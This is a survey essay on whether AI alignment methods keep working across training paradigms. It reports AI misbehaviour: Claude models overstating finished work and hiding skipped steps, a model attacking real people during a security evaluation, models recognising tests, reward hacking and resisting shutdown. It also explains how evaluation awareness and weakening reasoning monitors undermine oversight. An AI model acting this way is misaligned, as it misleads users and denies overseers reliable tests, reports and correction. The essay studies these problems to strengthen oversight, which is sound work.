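The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. The only model that both trained was GPT-OSS 120B, and neither found much misalignment in it. AISI's higher scores came mainly from the Olmo models, which, unlike GPT-OSS and Kimi, hadn't been through full post-training. One commenter on the second study suggested that earlier safety training may have separated cheating from malice in those two models. If so, the safety training kept working despite a badly designed reward, but nobody has tested this by repeating the experiment without that training.

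Imitation and reinforcement learning again had different effects: fine-tuning GPT-OSS and Kimi to imitate bad examples changed their general behaviour, while reinforcement learning mostly changed their behaviour on tasks similar to the training ones. The examples also differed, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. But the results suggest that "reasoning training" is too broad a category to predict how a model's character will change, since how the model learns from its data seems to matter.

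Neither study rules out a worse outcome with stronger models or longer training. The published record may also overrepresent successful attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning. Another commenter knew of several private attempts that had failed and were never published.

### Honesty about finished work

Refusals are relatively easy to test, because a model either helps with a dangerous request or doesn't. Honesty is harder to test, particularly when the user can't easily check the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes in detail one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

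According to this account, the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. For example, when the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, it skipped substantial parts and often didn't mention this in its report. On very hard tasks, the models also cheated fairly often without making it clear. The problems were worst on large tasks that a program couldn't easily check.

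A second copy of the model could catch some of this when used as a reviewer, but it was unreliable. It sometimes concluded from a write-up that the work was complete, occasionally even when the researcher had told it to look for the kind of cheating that had happened. When the researcher asked a model directly whether it had followed all its instructions, it usually admitted that it hadn't.

That admission helps separate honesty from ability, because a model that can't finish a task can still report that it is unfinished, and these models could evidently find the missing parts when asked. Redwood Research grants that many cases could be failures of ability. The behaviour also became more common near the limit of what the models could do. But Opus 4.6 did better than the less capable Opus 4.5, so the problem didn't simply grow with capability.

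Redwood attributes the problems to reinforcement learning that rewarded work for looking good to the grader on tasks that are hard to check. If so, the cause is less RLVR than an older weakness of RLHF, which is that the model can fool its judge. This remains a guess, because the account doesn't compare one model before and after a training stage. The account also describes unusually difficult work by one user, who had heard that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less. The author saw about a 70% chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year, but expected them to persist on tasks where human experts disagree.

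These models were therefore honest only in some settings. They rarely told obvious, deliberate lies, but their unprompted reports of how much they had done were unreliable. Anthropic's published assessments had described both models as very well aligned, so the tests behind such assessments may no longer measure what they should.

### Tests that models recognise

Golechha and colleagues found that their original graders worked well for Claude but marked smaller open models as misaligned when those models wrote gibberish, misread the question or discussed a topic academically. The tests worked after the researchers replaced the graders with a single one, based on Claude Opus 4.6, that flagged only clear ill intent. Much of the problem seems to have come from the smaller models' lower capability, since weaker models make more confused mistakes. A tool can therefore fail when it is applied to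 a weaker model as well as to a stronger one.

Test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is much harder to correct. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own measure for the same model was 43%.

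These figures measure different things. AISI's figure counts cases where the model considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools to read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which required evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice. By the same measure, the share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

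To see why this could ruin a test, suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 36% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.36 × 1% + 0.64 × 20%, or about 13%. If it suspects 96% of them, the measured rate falls below 2%. The model would look about seven times safer even though its behaviour in each situation hadn't changed.

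It is unclear how close real models come to this. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but says little about how much, or in which direction, this changed its behaviour. Golechha and colleagues tried to measure such an effect by putting different phrases at the start of a misaligned Olmo 32B model's instructions. Mentioning a test reduced its misalignment more than asking it to behave well did. They tried only two models, with small samples, and don't put much confidence in the effect.

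Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

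The apparent belief that nothing was real may therefore have been more an excuse for the bad behaviour than its cause. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, but a clean result is much weaker evidence than it used to be.

Tests still find faults. UK AISI describes a cybersecurity task that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. AISI built a monitor to count cheating in its evaluations and checked it against examples found by people. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its counts as minimum figures.

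The published figures don't show how much of the rise in test awareness comes from the training method, because they compare only finished models, not copies saved between training stages. The successive Claude models differ in both training and capability, and Cheema attributes the general trend to growing capability. Reinforcement learning might also contribute, since it gives a model long practice with artificial tasks and automatic graders.

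### METR's review of a safety case

Developers have to combine such tests into a judgement about whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. One supporting claim relied on experience with earlier Anthropic models, which assumes that lessons about one generation transfer to the next. The report acknowledged, among other limitations, that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

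In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

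A conclusion that depends on models having limited capabilities becomes weaker as models become more capable, even if the training recipe stays the same. A team that watched only for a new training paradigm could miss the point at which the conclusion stopped being true.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

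Ajeya Cotra's broader worry about such assessments, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. If it has, the models would keep scoring well on a benchmark after it had stopped working. Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. The companies evidently saw reinforcement learning as part of the problem, or at least as a stage where they could address it.

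### Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

In its December 2026 general assessment, AISI found that monitors that read a model's written reasoning were still useful but getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

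Interpretability may help where written reasoning doesn't. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes as it processes each token. A simple probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b so that p is close to 1 in examples where the model refuses and close to 0 where it doesn't.

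*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained such a probe on reasoning models, using equal numbers of refusals and other responses. In models with poor safety, the probe's refusal score stayed high during much of the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer. The models seemed to detect the harmful request and then lose the tendency to refuse it. The researchers chose examples for further safety training by the size of this drop, and the training restored the refusals.

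The researchers trained a standard probe on the hidden states of reasoning models, and it worked. They didn't apply a probe trained on an ordinary chatbot, so the study can't show whether an existing monitor would keep working without retraining. The probe found something that a test of final answers would miss, because a model that never recognised the danger could give the same answer as one that recognised it and complied anyway.

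A harder test is whether the network stores the same concepts in the same form after training. Du and colleagues' experiment with steering, which means boosting chosen features inside a model, offers some evidence that it does. The features that reinforcement learning had strengthened had a similar effect when boosted in the model from before that training. But those features mostly concerned layout, and a feature for deception or test awareness might be less stable.

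Researchers could run a similar check on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many simpler features. They would train it on the base model's activity, apply it unchanged to the reasoning model, and measure the share of activity it no longer captured. If that share grew with longer training on a model of fixed size, the training would be the likely cause, but if it grew mainly with model size under the same training recipe, scale would be a better explanation.

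Interpretability tools still produce usable readings on the newest models. Anthropic relied on them for its 43% figure, which includes cases where the model never mentioned a test in its output. But nobody knows the true rate, so we cannot tell how many cases the tools missed.

Researchers can measure this more directly by planting a hidden goal in a model and asking others to find it. Jordan Taylor of AISI, writing in a personal capacity, says such searches usually succeed when the model is aware of its goal. Searchers use tools that read the model's internal activity, or tricks such as writing the start of its answer for it. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that emerges during training. Taylor considers growing capability the main threat to oversight, because more capable models will be better at recognising their situation and evading checks, and their work will be harder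 for people to follow.

### Outcomes by method

The grades below describe how well the evidence supports each outcome, which may differ from how well the method works.

| Method | Outcome on reasoning models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existing refusals, after RLVR on ordinary tasks | Mostly work unchanged | Moderate: comparisons before and after training, though some other studies found reasoning models less safe |
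| Existing refusals, after fine-tuning on reasoning | Often weaker | Moderate: several studies agree, but their models and data differ |
| New safety training for reasoning models | Works after retraining, with gaps and sometimes many unnecessary refusals | Moderate: many positive results, mostly from the methods' inventors |
| Training on written rules | Works only in some settings | Weak: known attacks, but no clear comparison with older training |
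| Earlier safety training, when the reward favours cheating | Little wider misalignment in GPT-OSS 120B or Kimi K2.5 | Weak to moderate: two teams, few models, and no test without the earlier training |
| Inoculation prompting | Reported success at Anthropic, unclear in open models | Weak: one open experiment with six runs |
| Training for honesty about finished work | Works only in some settings | Weak: one researcher's experience with two models |
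| Behavioural tests | Still reveal bad behaviour, but a clean result means less | Strong that models suspect tests, weak on how far this changes their behaviour |
| Monitors that read written reasoning | Still useful, but becoming less reliable | Moderate: AISI's tests of several leading models |
| Probes for refusal | Work after retraining | Weak to moderate: one study, with no test of an old probe |
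| Steering with features found by comparing models | Carries over between a base model and its trained version | Weak: small models, and mostly features for layout |
| Searches for hidden goals | Usually find planted goals | Weak for goals that arise during ordinary training |

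## Which criteria would have predicted past failures?

Developers have made three large changes since 2018 to how they train leading AI systems. Between about 2018 and 2020, attention moved from agents that learned games or robot control by trial and error to language models pretrained on text. In 2022 developers used RLHF to turn pretrained models into assistants, and in 2024 and 2025 they began training models to reason. A criterion that is useful as a warning to safety teams should have picked out only the changes that broke alignment methods.

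The first change is the hardest test of the criteria because it was the largest of the three by almost any standard, yet the alignment method that later mattered most still worked after it.

### From Atari to GPT-2

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or score, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one in each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the agent trained on the rewards the network predicted.

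The robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. Atari games were harder, and even with 5,500 comparisons the agent never got past the first level of Qbert.

Researchers had used the same basic approach since at least 2012, on much simpler problems. In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had announced that February. They kept the central idea and rebuilt much of the rest:

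| | Games and robots, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Two short video clips | Four passages of text |
| Agent at the start | Untrained | Pretrained on web text |
| Reward model | A small group of new networks | The language model with a new last layer |
| Update | Policy gradient | Policy gradient |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | None | KL divergence |

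With 5,000 comparisons, the new version could make GPT-2 continue a story in a more cheerful or more vivid style. People preferred the resulting text to the original model's 86% of the time.

Summaries went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but liked them no better than the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences. The ratings were also noisy. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, raters agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

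The method's main weakness, that a model can exploit its judge, carried over to language models. It was already visible in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up endless rallies. They fixed this by collecting comparisons throughout training. The same fix helped GPT-2 with summaries but made no difference on the simpler style tasks. On the scale of four degrees of transfer failure, learning from comparisons counts as having worked after retraining.

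### Three methods that fell out of use

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from examples of someone doing a task. In 2018 many safety researchers hoped to use it to learn human values in general. One alignment researcher, who then considered this one of the most important problems to work on, now calls most of that work "basically useless" (*How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years*).

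However, modest versions of the method still work well on language models. Nobody has used it to infer human values as a whole, but that was also true with game-playing agents. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) learned a reward model from written examples alone and outperformed other methods that use only such examples. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a small classifier to tell expert answers from a language model's own, using a few features of each answer. Rewarding the model for answers that resembled the experts' improved it even after ordinary fine-tuning.

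Inverse reinforcement learning arguably never went away. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat learning reward models from human data as a form of it. Christiano and colleagues had already described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's reward.

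Impact penalties, which discourage an agent from changing more of the world than its task requires, have a worse record. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small puzzles to test methods like this. In one, the agent's shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. The agent's visible reward doesn't depend on the box, but a hidden safety score deducts 10 points for trapping it.

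A later penalty of this kind, attainable utility preservation, measures how far an action changes what the agent could still achieve:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀) |

Here, s is the current situation, a is the action the agent is considering, and a₀ is a default such as doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total reward the agent could still expect on side goal i after the action. Suppose there are two side goals, worth 10 and 8 if the agent does nothing. If pushing the box into the corner leaves them worth 10 and 2, the penalty is 6. If pushing it sideways leaves them worth 10 and 7, the penalty is 1.

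The approach had known problems before language models became dominant. Leike and colleagues pointed out that comparing an outcome with doing nothing fails when doing nothing would turn out badly. An agent might finish its task and then undo the benefits, to bring the world back to where inaction would have left it.

Language-model agents added a more basic problem. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) explains that these penalties need an environment whose state the agent can observe, which in practice has meant simple environments such as grid worlds. An agent that sends emails and edits a company's files can't observe everything it might affect. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) got a version to work on language-model agents by replacing the Q values with scores from separate overseers.

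An agent that earns nothing while it is switched off may learn to avoid interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved that some learning rules don't have this problem. For example, suppose a robot can earn 50 points by going down a corridor, but half the time an operator stops it there and sends it back with nothing. Q-learning, a common rule for game-playing agents, values the corridor by the best action available in it, so the corridor is worth 50. A similar rule called Sarsa uses the action that followed, including the operator's, so the corridor is worth 25. If a detour out of the operator's reach earns 40, Sarsa teaches the robot to take the detour and Q-learning doesn't.

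Orseau and Armstrong found that Sarsa is easy to repair. Policy-gradient methods, which are used in RLHF and RLVR, have the same fault, and Leike and colleagues say a simple modification can sometimes fix them too. But for several years hardly anyone needed this fix, because a language model that only writes text can't reach an off switch.

The problem returned with AI agents. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that models from several companies have resisted shutdown in experiments. It describes work by Schlatter and colleagues, who told models to allow themselves to be shut down. Most models were more likely to resist when this instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists six research agendas that address resistance to shutdown or modification.

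### Stopped working, or stopped being used?

All three methods lost most of their users, but only one has a clear technical failure to its name:

| Method | Did people stop using it? | Did it stop working? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from comparisons | No | No, once researchers had adapted it |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Largely, until its revival | No for narrow tasks; the general version had never worked |
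| Impact penalties | Largely | Yes in their original form |
| Safe interruptibility | Largely | Unclear; the proof for Q-learning never covered policy gradients |

The last row is unclear partly because policy gradients were already common in the game-playing era. Christiano and colleagues used them in 2017. The gap in the guarantee therefore predates language models, and few researchers checked whether the known repair would work on these models.

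Researchers may drop a method because their interests change, or because they no longer expect future AI to resemble the systems they hoped to make safe. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* describes a belief, held in 2018, that advanced AI would search through possible moves as AlphaGo did. Someone who gives up that belief has reason to abandon a method for such systems without testing it on anything else. The first change broke three of the four methods if we count disuse as failure, but only one if we require evidence that a method doesn't work.

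### Assistants and reasoning models

An example from Lambert's RLHF Book shows the second change clearly. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

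There is no well-documented case of this change breaking an alignment method. Learning from comparisons became a central stage of training, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, continued. But the lack of documented failures is weak evidence, because the new training was itself an alignment method, and researchers had few others for it to break.

The results for reasoning models were mixed: refusals mostly survived RLVR, for example, while a clean result on a safety test came to mean less. Set against the five criteria, the three changes look like this:

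| Criterion | Games to language models | Language models to assistants | Assistants to reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable framings | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| New exemplars | Yes: GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Yes: InstructGPT | Yes: R1-Zero |
| New dominant training signal | Yes | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure |
| Break in a scaling law | Impossible to say | No known break | Unclear |
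| Failure of existing tools | Partly | No known case | Partly |

Framings changed most in the first case, the move from training game-playing agents to pretraining language models. Researchers who trained agents judged them by their scores and worried about how the agents explored. Those who pretrained language models measured how well the models predicted text and no longer had to consider exploration. The later changes added new standards of success without removing the old ones, so they are rated only "partly" on this criterion.

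The dominant signal also clearly changed in the first case, from rewards to the next token. For the other two, the answer depends on whether we measure the signal's effect on behaviour or its share of computing power. According to the RLHF Book, DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning on R1, the model that made RLVR famous, and 2.8 million to pretrain its base model. The new signal therefore accounted for about 5% of the computing power.

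We can't apply the scaling-law criterion to the first change, because a score in Pong and a loss on web text don't belong on the same curve.

New exemplars appeared in all three cases, so this criterion doesn't distinguish 2022 from the other two. Changes that nobody lists among the big three also meet it. Direct preference optimisation, which appeared in May 2023, met it easily. That autumn, two successful open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, showed that the method worked with a lower learning rate, and developers of open models spent the next year copying and varying it. There is no sign that it broke the alignment methods of the time.

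### Why transfer failure can't predict itself

The fifth row of the table restates the outcomes, so it fits them perfectly but can't help anyone decide in advance which tools to rebuild.

The criterion could still be useful in a weaker form. Perhaps one tool tends to fail early and others follow. A safety team would then test its most fragile tool first and treat a failure as a warning about the rest.

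The record gives little support to the idea that one method's failure predicts the failure of others. Suppose an observer in 2019 had realised that impact penalties wouldn't work on language-model agents, and had concluded that the other methods of the game-playing era would fail too. They would have given up on learning from comparisons in the year Ziegler and colleagues got it working on GPT-2. In the 2022 change, there was no early failure to reason from. Among reasoning models, reports of finished work became unreliable, but probes for refusal worked after refitting. Nobody recorded when each tool failed, so we can't check whether any of them reliably failed first.

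An early failure does provide some evidence about similar methods. Relative reachability, another impact measure, also depends on observing the environment's state, so trouble with one such measure was good evidence of trouble with the other, but no evidence about a method that only needs people to choose between two answers.

### How little three cases can prove

Suppose we ignore every "partly" and reduce each change to a yes or no: did it break important alignment methods? Now replace a criterion with a coin, and flip it once for each change. The coin matches all three outcomes with probability (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. If we try five independent coins, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is

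1 − (7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.49.

So even if none of the five criteria had any predictive value, at least one would look like a perfect predictor about half the time. The real criteria aren't independent, since a new training signal tends to bring new standards of success. The more they overlap, the closer that chance comes to 1 in 8, which is still much too high for us to rely on a criterion's perfect record.

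Unclear verdicts raise the chance of a match by luck. If a criterion's answer for one of the three changes is debatable, its supporters can choose the answer that fits. The coin then has to match only two outcomes, with a chance of 1 in 4, and the chance that at least one of five succeeds rises to 76%. Most of the criteria have at least one debatable entry in the table. The outcomes are debatable too. For example, the first change looks like a disaster for alignment if disuse counts as failure, but fairly mild if failure has to be proven.

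A criterion would have to predict seven changes, all correctly, before the chance that at least one of five tossed coins would do as well fell below 5%. We have three changes so far, and at the recent rate of about three in seven years, the other four would take until the mid-2030s.

An obvious remedy is to count each pair of a method and a change as a separate case. With six methods for each change, we would have 18 cases instead of three. But pairs from the same change have a great deal in common, including the models, the researchers and the fashions of the time. Statisticians correct for this with

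effective number of cases = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of pairs, m is the number of pairs per change, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a change. If ρ is 0.5, the 18 pairs are worth about 5 independent cases. If ρ is 1, they are worth 3. We don't know ρ, and it would be hard to estimate from three changes.

A deeper problem, which more pairs wouldn't fix, is that each criterion gives only one answer per change, the same for every method. The training signal changed for both learning from comparisons and impact penalties, so that criterion can't explain why one survived and the other didn't. Most of the variation in the first change was between methods, and only the last of the five criteria captures it, after the fact.

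### Capability instead of kind

These failures may have little to do with paradigms. Each change also brought more capable models, and developers later optimised them harder. A more capable model finds more of the flaws in a reward or a test, and stronger optimisation makes it exploit them more. On this view, alignment methods gradually become less effective, and we blame the change in training because it happened at about the same time.

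The history of over-optimisation supports this. In 2017, an agent playing Pong exploited a learned reward, before anyone had trained GPT-2 with one. Gao and colleagues later found that the damage follows a smooth curve as training moves a model further from its starting point.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, provide a more direct test. They converted the 2017 gridworlds to text and gave them to language models without explaining the goals. In one puzzle, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a shortcut but is absent half the time. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same puzzle and lists the scores. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns 47 visible points but only 17 hidden safety points, while the longer route earns 41 of each. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 visible points and 13.4 hidden ones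 because it tended to take the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward. The visible score rose, but the hidden one didn't improve and sometimes fell. This held for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They argue that the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and settle on it before they discover a safer one. Prompts that encouraged exploration didn't help. An old problem reappeared in a very different kind of system, and more optimisation made it worse, as the capability explanation predicts.

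The same study also contains results that don't fit. It tested two versions of one 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, an ordinary one and one that reasons at length. These are their hidden scores:

| Puzzle | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | −9.1 | 48.4 |
| Absent supervisor | 5.4 | 12.3 |
| Off switch | 30.4 | 41.3 |
| Pushing a box | 34.1 | 22.8 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.0 | 3.8 |

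The reasoning version did better on three of the five puzzles, whereas it should have done worse overall if capability were the main danger. The off-switch result deserves little credit, though, because the model misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect, walked onto it, and concluded after its shutdown that it had picked the object up.

Impact penalties are another poor fit. The original way of calculating them fails because the agent can't observe everything it might affect, which would be as true of a weak agent with an email account as of a brilliant one. The type of training also matters, since fine-tuning on reasoning weakened refusals more than RLVR did.

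Capability probably explains a good share of the failures, especially where a model exploits a reward or recognises a test, but not all of them. Comparing equally capable models trained with different recipes would help to separate the effect of capability from that of the recipe. If a monitor caught 90% of bad behaviour in weak models and 70% in strong ones, whichever recipe produced them, capability would be the cause. If it caught 90% under the old recipe and 60% under the new one in equally capable models, the cause would be the recipe.

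### Ranking the criteria

Three cases can't establish how accurate each criterion is, but they can show when its answer becomes available and whether it raises obvious false alarms, meaning that a change meets the criterion while existing alignment methods keep working. From most to least useful:

| Rank | Criterion | Can a team see it before tools fail? | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New dominant training signal | Often, if the team asks where the feedback will come from | Some: arguably 2022 |
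| 2 | Incommensurable framings | Partly, from what developers plan to measure | Some, though people disagree about when a change meets it |
| 3 | New exemplars | Yes for teams that copy a published recipe, rarely for the inventors | Frequent: 2022 and direct preference optimisation |
| 4 | Break in a scaling law | Seldom, because the curve requires training runs | Very frequent, since most curves bend somewhere |
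| 5 | Failure of existing tools | No | None, by definition |

The first two criteria rank close together. A new signal ranks higher because a safety team can read the planned source of feedback in a training plan, whereas a change of standards depends partly on what people come to care about. This works only if the team looks at where the feedback comes from, because a signal's share of computing power or behaviour is usually clear only after training, when the tools may already have failed.

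Exemplars rank third because most copied training recipes cause no failures, even though a team can often anticipate a new recipe. Scaling laws also fail to predict some real problems, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Even the top-ranked criterion got its clearest success by luck. Someone applying it in 2019 would have concluded that methods from the game-playing era might fail, and impact penalties did. But they failed because language-model agents work in environments they can't fully observe. A game-playing agent with its old reward signal would have had the same problem if given access to the same company's files.

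## Is it better to check what each alignment method assumes?

Impact penalties stopped working when the field moved from game-playing agents to language models, but learning from comparisons still worked. We can explain the difference by listing what each method needs, but not by calling the change a paradigm shift. Impact penalties need an agent that can observe everything it might affect, while learning from comparisons needs only a person who can tell which of two results is better.

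A safety team could therefore skip the question of whether a change is a paradigm shift. Instead, it could list the assumptions that must hold for each of its alignment methods to work, then check which ones the planned training would violate. Unlike the five criteria, this check gives a separate answer for each method, so the team can see which methods to rebuild.

### RLHF, step by step

Suppose a company plans to train its next model on week-long agent tasks, while still using RLHF to teach it to refuse dangerous requests and report its work honestly. The safety team wants to know whether RLHF will still work.

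The team starts by listing RLHF's assumptions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, name two, that raters recognise good performance and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. Two more follow from how the method works. The training prompts have to resemble real use, because raters only judge answers to those prompts, and the weights have to stay roughly as RLHF left them.

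Next, the team compares the list with the training plan. A rater can read a chatbot's reply in a minute, but a week of agent work may include thousands of commands, so the rater will probably see only a summary. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) says that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable, and proposes modelling what the rater believes the system did. For example, a rater who reads "all tests pass" may give a high rating to a model that deleted the failing tests. A developer has to know what the rater saw to tell that the rater wanted working software and didn't approve of deleting tests.

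The assumption about prompts also looks doubtful if the RLHF prompts are mostly conversations and the model will mostly run code. The assumption that the weights stay fixed after RLHF holds if RLHF is the last stage and nobody fine-tunes the model later, but it fails if a long run of reinforcement learning on agent tasks follows.

Finally, the team looks for a cheap way to test each doubtful assumption before the full training run:

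| Assumption | What in the plan threatens it | An early test |
|---|---|---|
| Raters can judge the output | Raters see a summary of a week's work | Plant known faults in finished projects and count how many raters notice |
| The reward model represents their preferences | It learned from ratings of short replies | Compare its scores with careful human ratings of agent work |
| Training prompts resemble use | Few prompts involve tools | Give an existing model the same dangerous request in conversation and as a coding task |
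| The weights stay fixed | Agent training follows RLHF | Run a short version of that training on an older model and test its refusals again |

If raters missed most of the planted faults, the team would know that RLHF can't teach honest reporting on these tasks, even if it still works for refusals in conversation. The team could then add reviewers who read the full record of commands, or divide the work into parts that a person can check.

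### Methods that fail together

A company that doubts RLHF will probably rely on several methods at once, but this helps much less if they all share a weakness. Dung and Mai give the example of ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability is 10%, the same as with a single method.

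If there is even a 1% chance that some new condition disables all ten methods, the chance of total failure is at least 1%, a hundred million times higher than if the methods failed independently. Making each method a little more reliable in ordinary conditions would hardly reduce that chance. A new kind of training is worrying partly because it could be such a condition.

To look for shared weaknesses, Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven conditions. Besides RLHF, the methods include:

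- **AI feedback:** a model rates answers according to written rules.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will learn to outperform its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, and alter it.

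The table gives their assessment of whether each method could fail under six of the conditions.

| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
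| Training produces emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models generalise dangerously from alignment training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every condition that threatens RLHF also threatens AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so the three make poor backups for one another. Debate and representation engineering make better backups for each other, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition in the table that threatens both.

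The seventh condition is that developers can't or won't bear a method's "safety tax", which is mostly lost performance. The two remaining methods, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, have fewer technical weaknesses, but Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept the safety tax of either. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and training then combines their skills in a stronger one.

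They call the analysis exploratory, and some entries in the table are easy to question. They credit debate with exposing models that only pretend to be aligned, but the evidence is proofs that assume idealised conditions, and they know of no leading model trained with debate. They also treat every condition as equally important, although some may never occur.

The assumption in the first row can fail without a new kind of training. Feedback from an AI may work as long as the judge is nearly as capable as the model it rates, but it may fail if the next model is far more capable. A team that waited for a paradigm shift before checking its methods would miss this. If it had written down the assumption that the judge is not much weaker than the model, it could measure the gap.

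### Models that keep learning after release

Most developers freeze a model's weights before they release it. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing as people used the model. Developers want this because a frozen model can't permanently learn a new software library or a company's habits.

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk updated in February 2026, Chan argues that much of AI evaluation and alignment assumes a static model and would stop working once models can learn continually. Developers test a model before release and publish the results, but these may not describe the model after another month of learning. It would also cost too much to repeat the whole alignment training after every update.

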